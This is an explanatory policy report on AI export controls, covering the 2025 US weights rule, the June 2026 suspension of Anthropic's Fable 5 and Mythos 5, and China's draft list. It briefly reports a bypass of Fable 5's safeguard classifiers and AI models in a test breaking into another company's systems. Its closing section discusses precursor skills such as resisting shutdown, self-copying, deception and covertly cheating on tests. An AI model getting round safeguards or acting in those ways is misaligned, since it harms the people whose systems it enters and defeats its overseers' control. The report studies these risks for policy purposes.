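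An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10²⁶ operations would take 28 million chip-hours at full speed. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need nearly four months. Only a few companies could afford such a training run in early 2025. A developer can count operations during training, so it knows in advance that a model will exceed the threshold, but it learns of the model's dangerous abilities only after testing.

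The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its abilities. DeepSeek's V3, which performed about as well as leading American models, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s. Even if those chips had always run at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, they would have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A closed American model with the same abilities, trained with as few operations, would not have needed a licence.

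The entry left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, given how capable open models were at the time. A company therefore needed a licence to send its weights privately to a foreign customer, but not to publish the same weights.

The entry also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, so the effective threshold would rise as more powerful open-weight models were released. If power is measured by training operations, publishing the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have exempted all closed models trained with fewer, even though the entry's stated threshold remained 10²⁶.

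The moving floor made sense because requiring a licence to export a closed model achieves little if foreign buyers can download a better one. It also meant that officials no longer had to keep revising the threshold, which has been a problem with the nuclear and chip lists. But it let any developer in the world loosen the American control by releasing the weights of a strong model. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight releases, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so a Chinese company might have set the American threshold.

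The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, and companies headquartered there could receive listed weights under a licence exception. Countries under an American arms embargo faced a near-total ban. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while letting trustworthy countries and companies have it. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025.

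They never had to, because on 13 May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig says only that BIS decided not to enforce the rule's new requirements. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS repealed it in November 2026. The repeal removed the only list entry written for model weights, so nobody knows how well the control would have worked.

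### The letter to Anthropic, June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order invites developers to show the government certain models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. It states that it creates no mandatory licensing. By late June the government had not published the procedures or defined which models the order covered.

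Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look like harmful security work.

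Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and get help with finding software flaws. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

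The department used an "is-informed" letter, in which officials tell one exporter that particular transfers need a licence even if no list entry covers them. BIS had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. The method suits cases where officials know the product and the likely buyer, but this letter applied to buyers worldwide.

The government did not publicly explain its concern. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

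Public evidence supported this concern. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI system did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic also reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A foreign intelligence service with unrestricted access to Mythos 5 would probably have benefited considerably.

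Anthropic objected to the weight the government gave to one bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said no safeguards in the industry were perfect, and argued that recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people over such a bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

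Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, the letter denied foreign users almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, and the share escaping by substitution in the licences-per-stop formula was close to 1 for this bypass.

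Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had more to lose from the letter than anyone else. It reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, the tests cover only the bypass that Amazon found. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. An official who saw a narrow bypass within three days of release could reasonably have worried that a wider one was close, but a remedy would have had to last much longer than three weeks.

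The department began to relax the requirement on 26 June, when a further letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore Mythos 5, the less restricted product, to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5, the safer product, remained unavailable to everybody. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was then still discussing with the government how to widen access to Mythos 5 among its American and foreign partners.

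The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

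Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In effect, the company replaced a control on the whole model with a control on one skill. This restored everything else the model could do, but it made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Penetration testers had the same problem with the 2013 definition of intrusion software.

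The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could give officials a threshold for acting, as the nuclear list does for steel. But three of the four scores depend on judgement, and companies that sell AI models are writing the scale.

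### Is using a model an export?

The letter raised two legal questions that no court has yet answered. One is whether a model is "technology". American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A drawing of a valve is technology because a factory needs it to make the valve. According to Mayer Brown, the letter names no item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The obvious candidate is intrusion software, since the list already covers technology for developing it, but programmers wrote such software for years without AI.

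The classification matters most for foreign nationals inside the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, but not finished programs that a person only runs. If a model is ordinary software, a Canadian engineer who uses it in California has not received an export. BIS put the 2025 weights entry in the part of its list for technology, but Mayer Brown points out that the rule did not address whether a complete model counts as technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and refers to something else.

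The other question is whether remote access is an export. A user of Fable 5 exchanges text with a computer that Anthropic controls, and the model stays there. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting foreigners use software on a distant server is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the letter went out. In its 2022 answers on intrusion software, BIS applied the same reasoning to penetration testers who run their tools from an American server.

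Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and did not claim authority over models in general. Some output could be controlled. If a model wrote unpublished instructions for defeating a phone's defences and sent them to a user abroad, that text might be listed technology, just as if a person had written it. But BIS's 2021 licence exception would allow most such transfers to most countries, so this reading cannot easily support a licence requirement for every foreign person.

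The letter's legal grounds have limits. The 2018 Act expressly allows officials to impose an interim control by telling one person that a licence is required, which favours the government. But that power applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment, and the letter named two products that had been on the market for three days. The military intelligence rule covers only particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person regardless of country.

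Congress had begun to deal with remote access before the dispute. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary first determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules and their economic effects, but would not need their approval.

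The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its banking committee, where PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still lists it. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill would not make a model "technology", but that question would matter less if it became law, because its wording covers any controlled item.

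BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power avoids the problem because it ties the licence to the chips in a data centre, not to each customer's session. BIS presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments, and neither confirmed nor withdrew the June theory in it. China's draft control list of October 2026, by contrast, does not control access through websites and programming interfaces.

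The only known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company is American but has Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion alleges in its complaint that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes.

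Legion had good reason to frame the case that way, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. A company therefore has to show that officials acted outside their powers, not just that their decision was unreasonable. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which let the government argue that nothing remained to decide, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits. Anthropic, the company best placed to sue, chose to negotiate instead, and HSF Kramer advises other companies that this may be the faster route. As long as companies follow that advice, the department can use the same legal theory again without a judge having tested it.

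### Speed, precision and notice

| | Weights entry, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to comply | Four months for most provisions | 90 minutes |
| What needed a licence | Transfer of closed weights trained with 10²⁶ or more operations | Any foreign person's access to two named models |
| Lawful users cut off | None, because BIS never enforced it | Everyone using either model |
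| Notice to other developers | Published text and four months for comments | No published criteria |

The letter could take effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the model's weights and sold only access, which let it stop every use of the model. A government that finds out too late about a shipment of centrifuge parts cannot recall them, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has posted online. A model on a developer's own servers is therefore unusually easy to control after release, provided that the government can give the developer orders.

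Ninety minutes was too little time for precision, however. The letter specified the exact product and applied only to foreign people, but Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationality, so it could not make that distinction in practice. If, as a purely hypothetical figure, one user in ten thousand meant harm, the shutdown would have cut off 9,999 lawful users for each harmful one.

The weights entry would probably have affected very few people, because customers of a closed model never receive its weights and the few companies that owned such models already wanted to keep the weights from rivals. A closed model's weights have few lawful foreign buyers, whereas Fable 5, the finished system, was a mass-market product. Usually the component is common and the finished system rare, as in the invented figures used earlier. Mythos 5 was closer to the invented finished system because it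 had few users, and the exemption of 26 June showed that officials could vet them one organisation at a time.

The two controls also addressed different dangers. The weights entry would not have stopped a foreign user from getting round Fable 5's safeguards, because that user never touches the weights, and the letter would not have stopped a thief from copying the weights. Neither would have prevented an accident at a developer, such as the one Woodward and Rogoyski describe from July 2026, when OpenAI models in a test environment with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

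The weights entry set a numerical threshold, so other developers could have planned for it years ahead. The letter gave them no criterion, and they responded by asking the government before releasing models. At the administration's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The executive order calls such cooperation voluntary, but HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary it is when officials may impose an export control after a release they dislike. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical properties worry it, it could publish them in the temporary category it used for satellite imagery software in 2020, so that every developer would know the threshold.

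Companies that build on these models have had to adapt too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to find every internal tool that calls a restricted model and work out which foreign staff can reach it, even indirectly, since an employee may use a sales program without knowing which model it runs on. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. This could make a future restriction less damaging to Americans, but it would mean checking everyone's nationality.

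### The argument from allied defenders

The letter applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, was among those that lost access, while it was evaluating these two models. The control therefore interrupted some of the work that could have shown whether it was needed. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

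Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest case for allied access. They argue that AI is making attacks cheaper, and that defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws first. In July 2025, for example, a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its developers to fix it. Until then, only attackers had known about the flaw. A country whose enemies have such tools but whose defenders do not is like an under-resourced organisation with outdated computers. Its allies can put it in that position within days by restricting its access, even if they mean it no harm.

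The evidence on attacks supports the first step of this argument. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. The next step, that this makes organisations dependent on American models, is weaker, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organisations can fix without advanced AI. They expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

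Allied defenders who lose American models can turn to open-weight ones, but these are weaker. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. On a set of 41 recent browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap is closer to what a Mythos partner would lose than to what an ordinary Fable customer would.

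Attackers can also download Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. A restriction on American models therefore delays hostile services only while the gap lasts, and meanwhile it holds back friendly defenders too. A licence exception for vetted defenders in allied countries would prevent much of the harm to defenders. The exemption of 26 June did this for American organisations, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access.

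Promises may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States, built its own system, Galileo, because the Americans could deny it the GPS signal. Most countries cannot afford to train leading models, so they are more likely to run open-weight ones on their own computers. The strongest of those now come from China, whose government could also restrict future releases.

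## China's draft list of AI technologies, October 2026

Four months after the letter to Anthropic, China's government tried to define AI components by measurable values, as the nuclear suppliers do for steel and frequency changers. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

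The *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* from the law firm Hogan Lovells explains what "prohibited" and "restricted" mean. A Chinese company cannot export prohibited technology and needs a licence to export restricted technology. For unlisted technology, it only has to file the contract with the ministry.

The catalogue has covered some AI since August 2020. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, China then restricted "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", three weeks after President Trump's order against the video app TikTok. Read literally, the phrase covers almost any chatbot. A December 2022 draft proposed limiting it to Chinese and minority languages. The 2026 draft relies much more on figures. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*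 (2026), it should give companies expanding abroad more clearly defined restrictions.

### The values in the annex

The figures are in an annex to the announcement. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) goes through the annex by item code. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article from the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, gives the fullest set of values.

| Technology | When the draft would restrict it |
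|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: 10²⁶ or more training operations; 2 trillion or more parameters; a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations |
| Planning by an agent | Splits a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the splitting and 90 per cent success on the steps |
| Coordination among agents | 60 or more agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85 per cent consistency |
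| Tool use by an agent | 200 or more outside tools, with at least 90 per cent accuracy in choosing among them and 90 per cent success when combining three or more |
| Strategic decisions | All of: 20 or more steps of decision depth, or 10 or more agents; a response within 200 milliseconds while controlling 10 or more units; better than 90 per cent of humans on a standard game benchmark |
| Computing clusters | Techniques for connecting, scheduling and keeping in operation more than 10,000 accelerator cards |
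| Chip design | Processor, memory and flash designs with features such as manufacture at 14 nanometres or finer, or advanced packaging |

Parameters are another name for weights, so the two-trillion test counts a model's weights. The United States used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations for closed weights in 2025. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent that meets the planning, coordination or tool-use row needs a licence for that reason alone.

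Two of the draft's prohibitions depend on a model's training data or purpose. One would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and then offered as a service. The other would ban the export of high-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A model trained on "important data", a lower category, would need a licence. Khlaaf and colleagues had recommended restricting data, and the data entries do so indirectly. But inspectors cannot easily tell what a finished model was trained on, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records, as they do when they ask what a part was "specially designed" for.

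The chip entries cover design knowledge, so Chinese firms could still sell finished chips abroad. Rong considers the threshold low, since it would cover designs from Huawei's chip arm, Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT. Chinese designers need foreign factories, so the ministry promises automatic licences for sending a design abroad for manufacture.

The cluster entries count cards regardless of speed. By the American measure of processing performance, 9,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips are more than five times as powerful as 11,000 of its H20s, yet only the H20 cluster exceeds the Chinese limit. BIS's November rule on rented computing avoids this problem because it adds up the chips' performance.

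The announcement also names a group called information processing, without describing it.

### A threshold that rivals can move

The top-ten test can catch strong models that fall below a fixed limit on operations or parameters. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would have missed DeepSeek's V3. Rong reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the parameter limit but ranks among the world's ten best.

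A model's rank, however, depends on what other companies release. Suppose a Chinese model ranks eighth when its developer opens talks with a Brazilian buyer, and American companies then release three better models, pushing it down to eleventh. If it is also below the other two limits, its developer no longer needs a licence, although the model's capabilities have not changed. The control therefore stops applying to a model once better ones are common, without officials having to revise the number. The threshold in the American weights entry of 2025 moved in a similar way.

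The test relies on a model's rank, which doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. If the twenty best models could all help an attacker break into a power grid, those ranked eleventh to twentieth could still leave China without a licence.

The annex applies the test at the time of export and refers to "mainstream" public evaluations. According to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), these evaluations may concern performance, use or efficiency, and the draft does not name the rankings that qualify. Three rankings whose top tens did not overlap would put up to thirty models under control. A ranking by use would also cover cheap, popular models with no special ability, and low prices are one reason Chinese models have gained ground abroad. Until the ministry names the rankings, an exporter can look for one that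 places its model outside the top ten.

Developers can also influence their rank by submitting a weaker version or staying out of a ranking, though most will not do this with a product they want to advertise. A model that its developer keeps secret has no public rank, and such models worried officials. Reuters reported in July that the authorities were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Only the tests for operations and parameters would apply to an unreleased model, and outsiders need the developer's help to check either.

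### Agent skills as list entries

The agent entries try to set a score for a skill, which export lists have rarely attempted. Some of the scores are lower than they look. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step chain with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, if the steps are independent and every one must succeed. It would need about 96.6 per cent success per step to finish half of its attempts. The planning entry could therefore restrict an agent that fails at seven out of eight long tasks, although an agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better.

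For tool use, the hardest figure to meet is the 90 per cent that the entry sets for combining tools. An agent that picks the right tool 90 per cent of the time would get three picks in a row right only 73 per cent of the time.

These percentages mean little without a fixed set of tasks. Any competent laboratory will measure the same tensile strength for a given steel at 20 °C, but an agent may succeed at 95 per cent of the steps in booking travel and 60 per cent of those in repairing a large program. A developer could therefore get the result it wants by choosing the test. Rong's account of the annex mentions no standard test for planning, coordination or tool use.

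Users can also add skills to an agent after buying it. An agent is usually a model plus ordinary software that gives it tools and memory, so a developer could ship one with 199 tools and leave the customer to connect more. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed the same gap for frequency changers by listing the software that removes their performance limits. Doing the same for agents would mean listing a great deal of ordinary software.

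The entry on strategic decisions might accidentally cover game companies, because its conditions describe programs that play video games as well as systems that control drone swarms. According to Rong, systems from Tencent, NetEase and a company called 启元世界 already beat more than 99 per cent of top professionals at games such as *StarCraft II*. Companies could still sell games without a licence, but they might need one to transfer the decision engine inside a game. The benchmark of beating 90 per cent of humans also depends on which humans are counted. Most people have never played *StarCraft II*, so a mediocre program would meet it if everybody were included.

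### Malicious code and the search for flaws

Two entries deal directly with hacking. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code or mutating it, which means changing a program's form so that antivirus software no longer recognises it. It would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the ministry's reason for the prohibition, which is that the technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would endanger China and other countries if "non-state actors" obtained it.

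The division depends on how close each skill is to an attack. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it, but a program that disguises malicious code has fewer harmless uses. Their report gives only the titles of the two entries, with no scores, so the definitions matter more.

Consider how the entry on flaws would treat a Chinese security firm that has built an AI system for finding them and has a foreign bank as a client. The result depends on where the system runs:

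- If the bank sends its code to China and the firm returns a list of flaws, the system never leaves the country. The ministry's central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so the firm probably needs no licence. The ministry gave this assurance only about large models offered online, however, and the firm would want it confirmed for other tools.
- If the bank refuses to let its code out and asks the firm to install the system on its own computers, that is an export of restricted technology, and the firm needs a licence.
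- If the firm publishes the system as open-source software, it can expect an automatic licence.

The rule would thus be strictest about a transfer to one identified defender, which officials could vet, and most lenient about a release to everybody, including attackers. Banks and power companies are also the clients most likely to insist on keeping their code at home. A standing exception for defensive work would help. Since 2017 the Wassenaar list has exempted knowledge that researchers share to get a flaw repaired, but Xie and Huang mention no equivalent in the ministry's explanation. Sending a report of a single flaw may well fall outside the entry anyway, since the entry concerns the technology for finding flaws.

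The prohibition could also affect defenders. Penetration testers disguise their programs too, and makers of antivirus software generate variants of known attacks to test their products. They could argue that code is not malicious if the computer's owner has agreed to it. But the prohibition applies to the technology that generates the code, which can be the same for a tester and a thief, and no licence is available for prohibited technology. A demonstration exploit that opens the calculator would again be hard to classify, because it falls somewhere between finding a flaw and writing malicious code.

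The controls would also come late for the ordinary level of these skills, since anyone can already download Kimi K3 and the draft does not cover published technology. The cyber entries could still restrict a specialised system that is better than the open models and that its maker has kept private. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos has prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

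### Online access and local deployment

The ministry's main distinction was between using a model and receiving it. The following account of how it treats a restricted model combines the announcement and the ministry's answers as Xie and Huang report them.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), app, website or online software service | Not an export of large-model technology |
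| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of large-model technology |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| New open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Model already published | Outside the controls |

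The June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, required a licence for online access. The Chinese approach has some merit as a safety measure, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and cut off those who abuse it. But the approach does not itself require the developer to do either, and a foreign attacker whom officials would never license to receive a model could still open an account.

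The draft treats open release more lightly than a private sale, as the American entry on model weights did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, by Rong's account, but the controls cover only the closed ERNIE and not the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. The exemption applies only to what is already public, so developers still have to apply for each new release, though the ministry promises to approve nearly at once. This gives officials advance knowledge of every important open model and a procedure they could tighten later.

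The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers. According to EconoTimes, a person briefed on the matter told Reuters that researchers at major Chinese laboratories were seeking guidance on this. If sending weights to a rented data centre in Malaysia counts as an export, the developer would need China's permission to send them, and the data centre's owner might need US permission to rent out the chips.

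### The ministry's reasons and the reactions abroad

The ministry presents the revision as routine. In a question-and-answer text that the financial site JRJ (金融界, 2026) published as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, it says that the list has been revised regularly since 2001, that other major economies have similar controls, and that the draft is not aimed at any country. In a statement quoted in Chan's (2026) *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, the ministry also cites the need to keep AI "under human control". It expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, would get easier terms for sharing technology.

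Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the draft's approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, sees it as a response to Western countries' own requirements for sovereignty over key technologies. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned that the United States might retaliate and said the draft shows how fragile the two countries' trade truce is, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

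The commercial explanation fits many entries in the draft, such as solar cells and memory chips, which have little to do with AI escaping human control. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who gave preventing the outflow of core technologies as a purpose alongside national security. Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least 2 billion dollars. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and ordered the companies to cancel the sale in April 2026. The companies had done so by August.

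The cyber entries are different because concern about misuse can explain them without any commercial motive. The list's mix of safety and commercial purposes makes it harder to judge as a safety measure. An official trying to keep an agent from criminals needs to know who the customer is, but officials may also refuse a legitimate buyer to keep the agent from Meta.

### Registration and the wait for a final list

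One part of the plan took effect without waiting for comments. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party gain ownership or control of the firm that holds it. The last condition would have covered the Manus sale. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, observed that the requirement therefore extends to investments and corporate deals. It also applies to transfers that were already under way. Companies must report the parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The ministry can add other situations by notice.

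Registration is not a licence, and exporters must first work out whether their technology is on the list. A company that chooses a flattering test or ranking may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to register. Larger firms seem to have preferred to file. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had done so for some of its models. The speed of these filings suggests that registration is a light burden for well-staffed companies, but it does not show how officials would decide a contested licence.

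Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final list by early December 2026. Such a wait is normal, as China adopted the draft of December 2022 a year later. Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) reports that this revision deleted 34 items and added four, cutting the catalogue from 164 items to 134. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the next draft to 2 January 2025, and CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports that the final version, with new limits on battery technology, came out in mid-July 2025. If the AI entries take six to twelve months, they will become final between April and October 2027. By then, models now in the top ten may well have dropped out of it,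 and many more products will probably meet the fixed scores for agents than when officials wrote them.

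## Precursor capabilities as thresholds in AI safety policies

AI companies have set capability thresholds since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. The companies use these thresholds to decide what they must do themselves, such as guarding a model's weights more closely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that such policies contain little about who else may obtain a capability. China's draft instead uses scores for agent skills to decide which technologies need an export licence.

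### Working back from a dangerous capability

A developer first identifies an ability it does not want a model to have, such as copying itself onto other computers and continuing to run there without permission. It then works out which simpler skills the model would need, tests for each one separately, and decides in advance what to do if a model passes. Passing may require the developer to notify a government, strengthen security or delay release.

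*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) took the idea of precursor capabilities from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that could lead to an accident. It defines a precursor capability as a "but for" skill, a simpler one without which an action is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks. Lock-picking in turn takes tool skills and good hand-eye coordination, and before any of that the thief must be able to hold the tools.

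In 2024 the three companies disagreed about the precursors of autonomy, a model's ability to act for long periods without human help. Anthropic named eight, including acquiring resources, resisting shutdown, exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. OpenAI named seven, including a model's ability to program, improve itself and copy its own weights out of the company. Google DeepMind named two, a model's ability to acquire resources and its ability to keep extra copies of itself running. Only acquiring resources and self-copying appear on all three lists.

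If a skill is indispensable to a dangerous task, a model that lacks it cannot do the task, so failing a test for that skill is strong reassurance. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because the model may lack some other necessary skill. The reassurance also depends on the testers drawing out the model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

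### Zones tied to information sharing

Pistillo and Stix propose arranging the precursors of each dangerous capability in zones, by how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The lowest zone contains the system's ability to reason about itself. Higher zones contain, in order, the abilities to reason about who oversees it, to pursue a goal covertly, and to do so under strong oversight. The last zone before the red line contains the ability to cheat on tests without anybody noticing.

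The zones determine when developers share information, with whom, and how securely. Leading developers had already promised, in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to share details of risks with trusted bodies. Pistillo and Stix make that promise more specific:

- Developers report a precursor as soon as their own tests first find it, before they release the model.
- The reports go to government AI safety institutes.
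- The institutes handle the information more securely as it moves towards a red line, and classify it if necessary.
- Institutes in different countries warn each other, provided that the recipient can keep the information safe.

Existing practice was slower. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish the model's safety assessment until 8 August. European law gives developers up to two weeks to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities.

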